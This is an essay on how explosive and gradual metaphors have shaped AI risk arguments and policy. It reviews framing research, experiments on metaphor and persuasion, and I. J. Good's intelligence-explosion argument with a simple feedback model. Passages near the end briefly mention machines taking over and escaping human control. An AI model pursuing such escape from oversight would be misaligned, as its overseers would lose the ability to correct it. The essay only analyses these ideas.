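# How explosive and gradual metaphors have shaped AI risk arguments and policy

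## What metaphors do in an argument, and how their influence can be tested

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its progress by comparing it with something else. Some write of an explosion, a takeoff, a race or a fire. Others expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, or worry that people will gradually lose control of their affairs to it. These comparisons imply different speeds, and speed affects how much warning there will be, who could still act on it, and whether a law that takes five years to pass would come in time. Researchers, journalists and officials use all of these comparisons. It is much harder to establish whether the comparisons have changed anyone's mind or any government's policy, because people also choose words that fit views they already hold.

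Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The industry had not fully reached that point in August 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that parts of the loop were falling into place, but that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. An intelligence explosion is the very fast growth in capability that recursive self-improvement might cause. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Explosion and takeoff are metaphors that researchers now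 use as technical terms.

### Source, target and frame

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. Flusberg and Matlock's encyclopedia entry *Metaphor* (2026) gives everyday examples such as "swimming in" debt, where debt is the target and swimming is the source. In "intelligence explosion", the target is the growth of AI capability and the source is an explosion.

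*The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) makes the best-known argument that metaphor is part of thinking as well as style. It argues that people understand abstract things by borrowing the structure of more concrete ones, a view now known as conceptual metaphor theory. English speakers treat time as money, so they spend it, budget it, invest it and run out of it. Because money is a limited resource, the metaphor implies that time is too. Lakoff and Johnson call such implications entailments.

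They also describe what a metaphor carries over. An activity such as war has participants, parts, stages, an order of events, causes and a purpose, and someone who thinks of an argument as a war applies that structure to a conversation. The race metaphor for AI works the same way. A race has rivals, a start and a finishing line, the purpose is to come first, and one runner can gain a place only if another loses one. Anyone who thinks of AI development as a race therefore assumes that it has a finishing line, without having to argue for it.

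Lakoff and Johnson argue that "each metaphor hides more than it highlights" and that people need several inconsistent metaphors to grasp anything abstract. *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), from the European Parliament's research service, argues that the race metaphor emphasises competition over cooperation. The everyday word "explosion" hides a distinction that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws between two kinds of growth. One heads for a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite at a finite date. The other is faster than exponential but has no such asymptote.

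Flusberg and Matlock report that some critics think conceptual metaphor theory relies too heavily on language as evidence about thought, since people may say that they "attacked a position" without thinking of fighting. Researchers have also failed to replicate some of the early experiments, including studies in which holding a warm cup made people judge others as "warmer". A large body of other work, on behaviour, gesture and different languages, still supports the theory. On one rival account, people understand a new metaphor as an analogy, comparing source and target piece by piece, but treat a familiar one as an ordinary category. If that is right, an AI specialist who has written "takeoff" for fifteen years may no longer think of aircraft at all, and counting the word in that person's papers would reveal little about how the person reasons.

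Framing is broader than metaphor. The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting certain parts of a subject and making them easier to notice and remember, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news. News stories that used it presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and it need not involve a metaphor.

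The plain sentence "AI systems now do part of the research that leads to better AI systems" can be rewritten in four ways, each of which influences a reader differently. A metaphor is a quick way to produce several of these effects at once.

| Metaphor | The sentence rewritten | Problem and cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI systems have lit the fuse of an explosion in AI. | Growth feeds on itself, too suddenly for anyone to react. | Lighting the fuse was reckless. | Take precautions beforehand, or do not start. |
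| Race | Laboratories whose AI systems do research are pulling ahead in the AI race. | A rival may get there first, because it tried harder or because others hesitated. | Falling behind is a failure of duty. | Speed up, or hold the rival back. |
| Fire | AI research has caught fire, and nobody knows how far it will spread. | A spark met fuel while nobody was watching. | Somebody was careless. | Install alarms and firebreaks, and respond early. |
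| Slow climb | With AI systems carrying part of the load, AI research has gained a little height on a long slope. | Progress is laborious and comes from many small gains. | Patience is sensible and panic is not. | Watch, and adjust on the way up. |

All four versions could describe the same month's work in the same laboratory. The metaphors mostly add a forecast. The plain sentence leaves open what happens next, while each metaphor leads readers to expect what usually follows a lit fuse or a slow ascent.

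A threat model describes the problem and its cause in full, including who or what causes harm, by which steps and how fast. The remedy is an intervention, an action that people take to reduce a risk, such as a research programme, a law, an export control or a pause in development. If metaphors matter to AI policy, it is because they lead people from one threat model to one set of interventions and away from others.

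### Where a metaphor could enter policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 review *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas makes the case that metaphors matter and describes five stages at which one can affect a technology and the response to it.

- Innovation. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, campaigners attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, and Soviet research turned away from "thinking machines".
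- The study of effects. A comparison attracts some disciplines and leaves others cold. Likening software code to legal text brought lawyers to study what code does in society.
- The agenda. Vivid language about injuries helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. The same approach worked less well against "killer robots".
- Policymaking. Officials who think of AI systems as products reach for product-safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, or of the physics laboratory CERN, carry assumptions about what sort of thing AI is.
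- Legislation and the courts. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may keep some of that protection. If the court regards the chatbot as a producer of new content, the maker may have to answer for the output.

Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI and the concerns each one highlights. They fall under five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for and what side effects it has. "Black box" draws attention to opacity and accountability, "stochastic parrot" to bias and lack of understanding, and a comparison with nuclear weapons to geopolitics and races between states. None of the 55 is itself an explosion, a takeoff or a race. The list covers what AI is and does far more than how quickly it changes, so metaphors of pace are mostly missing from the fullest catalogue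 available. The gap extends beyond Maas's list, since Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of recent research, found no academic metaphor analysis focused on the language of AI safety, such as "guardrails" and "alignment".

Maas's cases make influence plausible at each stage, but many of them show only that a metaphor and a policy occurred together. For more than a decade, the US military described "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict, alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas credits this language with helping to expand the military's role in cybersecurity and to create US Cyber Command. It may have done so, but a military that wanted a larger role also had good reason to prefer language that supported one.

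### The rival explanation

That doubt applies whenever a metaphor and a policy appear together. People may choose a metaphor because it suits a policy they already want. An official who wants money for domestic laboratories, for whatever reason, will find "race" a convenient word.

Research on historical analogies in foreign policy, a neighbouring field, offers direct evidence that politicians can use analogies to justify decisions rather than to make them. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) examined decisions by members of the US Congress during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1991. Members compared the crisis to Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and to the Vietnam War. The study found that ideology and party determined members' choices, and that members mostly used the analogies afterwards as justification.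 It covered only one crisis and one legislature, and politicians who must defend a vote in public have more reason than most people to look for a respectable parallel, but much AI policy comes from people in the same position.

The political scientist Alan Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, explains why it is hard to tell whether an official acted on beliefs or incentives. Politicians have strong incentives to hide self-interest and offer high-minded reasons, so the public record makes ideas look more influential than they are. Voters and legislatures also tend to give power to people who already share their aims, and an official's beliefs and incentives then favor the same decisions.

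Metaphors can shape people's beliefs, and beliefs can also shape which metaphors people prefer. In *The metaphor police*, Thibodeau, Crow and Flusberg (2017) asked people whether "guardian" or "warrior" better explained the job of a police officer. People split almost evenly, and their choice strongly predicted their beliefs about policing and criminal justice, as we would expect if people choose metaphors that fit what they already believe. But when the researchers used one of the metaphors to explain the job, people's attitudes shifted to match it, and "guardian" made them more favourable to the police.

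A metaphor chosen for convenience might still help persuade others. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026) reports experiments in which Americans had more confidence in a leader's decision when the leader defended it with a historical analogy. Appeals to experts worked equally well, which suggests that much of the gain came from giving any reason at all. A metaphor may have given someone the idea for a policy or helped win support for it later, and these two claims require separate evidence.

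### Five tests

Five questions help to separate influence from mere company.

1. What does the metaphor imply if someone takes it seriously? This means working out the entailments as Lakoff and Johnson do, from the participants, stages and ending of the source. An explosion leaves almost no time between the first sign and the damage, so it favours precautions over emergency response. The answer is no evidence of influence, but without it there is no way to tell which policy would count as a match.

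2. Do the texts that use the metaphor also propose the matching remedy? A writer who speaks of a race and then asks for a treaty has not followed the metaphor where it leads. Even a perfect match shows only that word and remedy travel together, and Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience.

3. Did the metaphor come before the policy, and did it reach the people who made it? Jacobs asks for evidence of three things: that the decision-makers held the idea, that it shaped their choice, and that it was not just a product of their circumstances. Private records count for more than speeches. Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam War, which Jacobs takes as a model, draws on closed-door discussions in which American officials reasoned about Vietnam again and again by way of Munich and Korea. Silence can be telling too. The German officials who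 designed the first public pension scheme, in 1889, thought of it as insurance and argued like actuaries. In the surviving records they never discussed whether a later government might raid the fund, and within 30 years politicians had emptied it. Constancy is another clue: a belief that somebody keeps after it has become inconvenient is more likely to be sincere. For policies only a few years old, most such records are still closed, and public statements and dates have to carry more weight than they should.

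4. Did the same metaphor also serve opposite policies? If it did, the metaphor alone cannot explain why anyone chose one of them. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, describes how three members of one administration drew on Vietnam after the attacks of September 11, 2001. President George W. Bush feared losing the public's trust, Colin Powell saw a war without a coherent plan, and Donald Rumsfeld wanted relentless bombing, because pauses reminded him of Vietnam. Fire is as flexible. In Maas's list it stands beside electricity and the combustion engine as a technology useful nearly everywhere, which is a reason to spread AI. In a warning about AI, fire is something to put out.

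5. Do experiments show an effect? An experimenter who gives one metaphor to some readers and a different one to others, at random, removes the reverse-causation problem, because the readers do not choose. What remains uncertain is how far the result carries. Volunteers who read a paragraph once have less at stake than a minister with advisers and a budget, and they seldom hear the other side's metaphor straight afterwards. The shifts in opinion are also often small.

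## What experiments show about metaphors and policy opinions

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether people would propose different responses to crime if a report called it a beast rather than a virus. They first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or beast. For a virus infecting a city, everyone suggested finding the source and preventing the spread. For a wild beast, everyone suggested catching it and then killing or caging it. If people carry this knowledge over to crime, "virus" should make them favour prevention and social reform, and "beast" should make them favour police and prisons.

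In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about Addison, an invented city with rising crime. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and was "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the paragraph, mostly crime statistics, was the same for everyone. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences, more jails) and reform (jobs, education, a search for root causes). Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied the design.

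| Design | Answers counted | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases; people wrote their own answers | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One metaphorical word, in the first sentence; people wrote their own answers | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, but people first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One metaphorical word, in the first sentence; people chose a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
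| The same word moved to the last sentence; people chose a topic to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

A single metaphorical word was enough to influence people's policy opinions, but only when it described crime and came first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor affects how people read what follows. For example, readers interpret a phrase such as "defense systems have weakened" differently depending on whether they have a beast or a virus in mind. In the fourth experiment, people chose what to find out before advising the city, and they tended to choose topics that matched the metaphor. Few people recognized this influence. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and most pointed to the statistics.

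The one-word metaphor also had a large effect, shifting people's answers by 18 to 22 percentage points once the researchers had used a follow-up question to classify answers that asked only for more police. By comparison, Republicans differed from everyone else by about 8 points. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two psychologists found the effect again when people chose from a list of policies, even among those who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

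### A failure to replicate, and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) raised three objections to the design in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. The report on Addison contained other metaphors, such as the weakened "defense systems", so the effect might not come from one word. They therefore wrote another set of texts without the supporting metaphors. No group had read a version without a metaphor, so they added one that began "Crime is a problem". Nobody had asked participants for their opinions beforehand, so in two of their four experiments they asked about policy both before and after the reading.

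The first experiment involved 253 people in the Netherlands and used the real city of Almere. The second involved 259 Americans and used the invented city of Addison. The third, with 252 Americans, left out the opening questions in case they had influenced the answers. The fourth repeated the third with 1,026 people to detect a smaller effect. Each person ranked five policies and received a score from 0 to 2 for how many of their top two were about enforcement.

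The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Opinions did change after people read about crime, whichever version they read. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second. Some of that rise may come from asking people the same question twice, but it suggests that a plain report of a danger can change opinions, and that observers might credit the change to the report's metaphors.

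Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who wrote the original study, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that the first three of the Steen experiments were too small and that the scoring was out of date. One of the five policies combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In 2011, people rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, and combined the relevant part of the largest Steen experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0% of the "beast" readers and 29.6% of the "virus" readers chose enforcement. Under the old scoring, the "virus" readers in the same data had chosen enforcement more often than the "beast" readers.

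A result is fragile if it reverses when one answer is classified differently, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. The reply also reports a better test, a further experiment in which 521 people chose between just two policies, more street patrols or better schooling and after-school programmes. Of those who had read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read "virus". The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.039), so the effect seems to be real but much smaller than in 2011. In the newer data, the gap between Republicans and others was 10 to 20 points and the gap between the metaphors was 5 to 7, so party now mattered more than metaphor.

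Thibodeau and Boroditsky also doubted that "problem" was a neutral comparison. When they asked 248 people how severe each wording made crime seem, "beast" and "virus" scored about 80 out of 100 and "problem" scored 58. Removing a metaphor usually makes the issue seem less severe, which makes it hard to measure the metaphor's own effect.

A German replication was inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) gave a translation of the original report to 115 people, nearly all of them students. "Beast" again led to more proposals for enforcement, and the researchers call the study a successful replication. But the effect was significant only when they excluded answers that mixed both kinds of proposal equally, about a quarter of the total, and used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only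 in the expected direction. With the original way of counting, the effect was not significant.

### What 91 experiments show together

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. The most useful one here appeared in 2019 and covered 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017 on metaphor in political texts. The experiments had 34,783 participants in total, and about two thirds of the experiments were from the United States. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one. The results are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

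The overall effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. Suppose 1,000 people read a plain article about a proposed law and 500 of them end up in favour. If opinions follow a bell curve and a metaphor shifts everyone towards the law by 0.11 standard deviations, 544 would be in favour instead. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other results.

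| Result | Experiments | Cohen's d | In favour, out of 1,000 (500 without the metaphor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 91 | 0.11 | 544 |
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 | 516 |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 587 |
| Effect on beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 614 |
| Effect on attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 540 |
| Effect on intentions | 10 | Not significant | – |

Metaphors seem better at changing people's beliefs, such as their views about facts, blame and the size of a threat, than at changing their attitudes, such as support for a policy. The 91 experiments showed no clear sign that metaphors change intentions, such as plans to vote, and none measured actual political behaviour.

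Experiments on metaphorical words change a few expressions in a text, for instance by writing that the European Union is "under fire" and "losing ground" in the euro crisis. In experiments on metaphorical concepts, a comparison organises the whole text, which need not contain any metaphorical words. An election story built around who is ahead in the polls treats the election as a race even if it never mentions running. An article that mentions an "AI race" once is closer to the experiments on words, where the effect was 0.04. If the article ranks countries by who is ahead in AI, it is closer to the experiments on concepts, where the effect was 0.22.

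The larger figure is also harder to interpret. Two versions of a story that differ in their whole approach also give the reader different information, which may account for some of the effect. Frames were classified as metaphorical or literal by their names, so a "game frame" counted as metaphorical and an "issue frame" as literal. Concepts also had about half the effect (0.11 against 0.23) when the topic was science or education, which included climate change. AI may well belong in that group.

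Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to shelve the rest, gave mixed evidence. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which would be expected if small studies were published only when they found an effect. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. But a method that estimates how many studies are missing found only one, and adding it left the average at 0.11. The spread of significance levels gave no sign that researchers had manipulated their data. The meta-analysis concludes that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than its estimate.

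The meta-analysis does not include the 2011 crime experiments. They compared two metaphors with each other and had no version in plain language, so they could not show how much either metaphor changed people's opinions. The four experiments by Steen and colleagues included a plain version, and they are in the meta-analysis. On the same scale, the difference between the two metaphors was roughly 0.5 in the first crime experiment and roughly 0.2 in the two-policy experiment of 2015. Because the two metaphors shift opinion in opposite directions, the difference between either one and plain language should be smaller, which would put the 2015 result not far from the meta-analysis average.

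An effect this small also helps to explain why individual experiments disagree. A researcher needs about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.11. The 91 experiments averaged about 380 participants. Most experiments of that size would miss the effect, and those that detected it would tend to overestimate it. Even the largest of the Steen experiments was designed to detect an effect of roughly 0.2, about twice the average.

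Another meta-analysis covered experiments from 2001 to 2015 on a wider range of topics. It found a correlation of 0.09 between metaphorical wording and persuasion, or a Cohen's d of about 0.18. This effect is larger, but still small by the usual convention.

Newer studies test when metaphors persuade, rather than whether they do. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, ran three experiments, with 331, 301 and 608 people, using an invented newspaper column that called for the United Nations to intervene in a conflict. Depending on the version, a whole region would be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or simply "involved". The effects they report are mostly indirect. In the first experiment, fresh metaphors made readers rate the text's quality more highly, and readers who rated it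 more highly judged the policy more favourably. This effect did not appear in the other two experiments, which used a shorter column. In those, readers found fresh metaphors more novel, those who noticed the novelty liked the text more, and those who liked it more supported the policy more. These indirect effects are weaker evidence than a plain difference between groups, because experimenters can randomly assign metaphors but not readers' opinions of the text. Ahrens and colleagues also cite experiments in which metaphors made a text less persuasive.

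### War, race and fire

The average of 91 experiments covers many different metaphors, but two studies tested metaphors closer to those used for AI. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, compared three versions of a short news article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The versions described a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. According to The Conversation, about 3,000 Americans took part, and the wording differed only slightly between versions: the country wanted to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and to "go after" it in the race version.

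Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to save energy and change their habits. They also agreed more with the evidence that people are causing climate change, although everyone read the same facts. It made no difference whether the targets were in the near or distant future. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so those who read the race version saw, if anything, slightly less urgency than those who read no metaphor. This is surprising because commentators often blame the word "race" for haste.

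This result does not carry over directly to the AI race, because companies and countries are racing each other to get the technology, whereas everyone is on the same side in a race against climate change. The experiment shows that "war" and "race" can have different effects when applied to the same subject, but it did not test a race between rivals.

The effects of war metaphors also vary. Studies cited by Ahrens and colleagues link the idea of fighting an illness both to a kinder view of patients and to more fatalism. Other research suggests that war metaphors can discourage restraint, such as staying at home during an epidemic. Yet in the climate experiment, "war" encouraged people to use less energy, which is also a form of restraint. The same metaphor may therefore have different effects on different subjects.

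The linguist Hart tested fire metaphors in *'Riots Engulfed the City'*. Hart objected that the crime experiments did not show that journalists or politicians really call crime a beast or a virus, or that those who call it a disease want reform. Politicians can also use disease metaphors to argue for enforcement. After the London riots of 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron argued for tough measures by describing British society as "sick" and infected by gang culture.

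Hart began with a metaphor that newspapers use, which describes unrest as fire. Reports on the 2011 riots said that a death "sparked" them and that they "raged", "spread" and "engulfed" cities. In two experiments, Hart measured whether people would support police use of water cannon against unrest. Images of fire increased support, and so did fire metaphors when there were no competing images.

That condition matters because most news includes pictures and most public arguments meet opposition. The remedy in this experiment, the water cannon, also fits the fire metaphor unusually well. Water puts out fires, and rioters often start real ones, so some readers may have taken the metaphor half literally. AI has no equivalent remedy, so people who think of AI progress as a fire still have to work out what would put it out, and they could choose different policies, such as a pause, a safety test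 or an export ban.

### Fire and waves in news about Covid-19

The linguist Elena Semino has studied how people used fire metaphors during the Covid-19 pandemic. Her textual analysis shows what a metaphor allows a writer to express, but it does not measure any effect on readers.

For *Covid-19 and metaphors*, a June 2020 blog post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, Semino searched about 400 million words of English-language news and found 37 different fire metaphors for the disease. Some conveyed danger, as when an American epidemiologist spoke of a "forest fire that may not slow down". Others marked a stage of the pandemic. In May 2020, the Irish prime minister described the virus as a fire in retreat and wanted every ember put out, to warn people that low case numbers did not mean they were safe.

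Writers also used fire to explain contagion and justify rules. One article compared people to trees, the virus to a fire moving through the forest, and quarantine and social distancing to firebreaks. Another described infected people as breathing out invisible embers, which masks caught. Semino notes that such images show how people endanger one another without assigning blame, since trees are not at fault for burning. *Not Soldiers but Fire-fighters* (2020) recommends fire metaphors as particularly apt for the pandemic because of this flexibility.

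The contrast between fire and wave metaphors bears more directly on policy. In September 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson said that Britain would see a "second wave" and that this had been "absolutely inevitable". Waves follow one another whatever anyone does. Semino points out in *COVID-19* that the image suggests infections rise because of the virus itself, and that it can draw attention away from what a government did or failed to do. A forest fire is also dangerous, but people can control it if they act quickly and can often prevent it by looking after the land, so only the fire metaphor implies that someone should have been watching for the danger. Writers can likewise describe rapid AI progress as a wave that is coming anyway or as a fire that somebody could contain.

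Readers may not draw the conclusions that a metaphor implies. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, compared textual analyses with experiments and found that analysts typically report strong effects in line with the metaphor, more so than experimenters do. Part of the gap may arise because analysts tend to study real metaphors that are more negative and extreme, while experimenters often write mild ones for invented cities. Analysts who have worked out what a metaphor implies may also assume too easily that the audience has done the same.

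### Repetition and people in power

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read one short text once, whereas the public has heard about an AI race for years. When an experiment had exposed people to a frame several times, the 2019 meta-analysis used only the first exposure, so its average does not measure the effect of repetition.

Repeating a metaphor might strengthen or weaken its effect, and the experiments described here do not settle which happens over several years. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out in their reply that their experiments changed a single word, whereas people in real debates extend a metaphor, repeat it and support it with further information. Their 2011 finding about topics to investigate suggests how the effect could grow. A reader who starts with "beast" looks for facts about police and prisons, and those facts then make the metaphor more convincing. However,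 some researchers argue that a metaphor persuades only when people notice that it is one, and few people notice this about an expression they have read many times.

These experiments provide even less evidence about officials, executives and legislators, because the participants were mostly students, online workers and members of survey panels. Steen and colleagues cite conflicting research on how political knowledge changes the effect of frames. Some studies find that frames work best on people who know little about politics, and others that they work on people who know a fair amount. It is therefore unclear whether metaphors affect people in power less because they know more and have more at stake. Firm prior commitments might make people somewhat less susceptible. In the 2011 crime experiments, Republicans, who favoured enforcement more to begin with, were less influenced by the metaphor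 than other participants.

An average can also mislead when only a few people decide. Among voters, 44 more supporters in every thousand could swing a close referendum, but a ministry has too few decision-makers for an average to reliably predict what they will do. An effect of 0.11 could mean a slight shift in everyone, or no shift in most people and a large one in a few. If one of those few is drafting an export control, the metaphor matters a great deal, and no survey experiment would detect it.

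## The intelligence explosion in Good's 1965 paper

The phrase "intelligence explosion" is about sixty years old. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, used it in a paper on how to build a machine cleverer than any person. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted the argument into one paragraph. Its steps are these:

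1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first such machine people would never need to invent anything else, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

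Step 3 is sound enough, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine and a machine much better than people at design should be able to improve on it. But step 4 does not follow from step 3. Repeating step 3 produces ever better machines, but their ability could keep rising while staying below a fixed level. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, their total never reaches twice the first. Good also gives no timescale in the paragraph. A machine that took forty years to design its successor would satisfy steps 1 to 3, but nobody would call the result an explosion. Good also had to assume that the gains do not shrink too quickly, that each round is short, and that work other than design, such as making chips or running experiments, does not hold the process up.

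The condition in step 5 is partly circular. If a machine will truthfully explain how to control it, and people can tell that the explanation is true, they have already solved much of the problem of control, so some of that work must be done before the machine is built. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends for a book on AI, notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paragraph often leave this condition out. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it, so the conditional statement reads as a promise.

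Writers also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wanted it built soon in 1965, but by 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from a friend of Good's, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction" and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The intelligence explosion metaphor has therefore accompanied opposite views on whether to build the machine.

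### Turing's atomic pile

Fifteen years before Good's paper, Turing compared minds with nuclear reactions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. When a neutron enters an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, it causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below the critical size but may grow until it destroys the pile if the pile is big enough. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them, while a few are supercritical and may turn one idea into a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

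Turing wrote about ideas multiplying inside one mind and Good about machines designing machines, but both described a threshold above which a process feeds on itself. There is some evidence that Good borrowed the image. The two men were friends and had discussed intelligent machines during the war. Good's 1951 review of a book on computers already mentioned a "threshold" between machines inferior and superior to people, which a machine would probably reach if it could do its own programming. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM, which the company printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once people had designed a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. In the next paragraph he said that a mechanical brain would probably not be very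 useful until it was near "the critical size".

A reader in the 1950s would have associated both "explosion" and "critical size" with nuclear physics, but the lecture never mentions atoms, neutrons or piles. Much of it is about how many nerve cells a brain contains, so "critical size" may simply mean a big enough brain. In a 1996 interview that Barrat describes, Good said that work on artificial neural networks had moved him to write the 1965 paper. Another possible influence was the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in a 1949 lecture, not printed until 1966, that machines that build other machines could become "explosive" above a critical size. None of these documents shows that Good took the image from nuclear physics, so the connection is only a reasonable guess.

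In 1993 the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised another metaphor, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway process but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be nobody's tool. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula breaks down. The metaphor implies that nobody can foresee what lies beyond that point. It leaves people less to do than the metaphor of an explosion, which they can at least try to prevent.

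### The feedback in numbers

If each event in a chain reaction causes 0.9 further events on average, one event leads to 0.9 events in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and about 10 in all before the reaction dies out. If each event instead causes 1.1 others, the fiftieth generation has about 117 events and the numbers keep growing. A small increase in the average, from just under one to just over one, can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into a runaway one.

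How fast the reaction grows also depends on the generation time, the delay between an event and the events it causes. Fifty generations of growth take less than a minute if the generation time is one second, but 25 years if it is six months.

AI research can feed back on itself in a similar way. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Because the work is also done twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

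| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 14.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When r is 2, the first four doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The intervals keep shrinking, and the model fits infinitely many doublings into 41 months, so it must stop describing the real world before then. When r is 0.5, the doublings take one, two, four and eight years. The software still improves, but by the same absolute amount each year.

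Research differs from a nuclear chain reaction in two ways that matter for the metaphor. A chain reaction dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more on average, whereas research with r below one only slows down. Research also doesn't change abruptly as r passes one. Moving from 0.9 to 1.1 roughly halves the time needed for a thousandfold improvement, from 14.5 years to 7.7. Neither case looks much like an explosion, though the difference would matter a great deal to anyone drafting a law.

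### What the word "explosion" adds

One can state the feedback argument without the word "explosion." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance at 41–60%, and the answer had barely changed since 2016.

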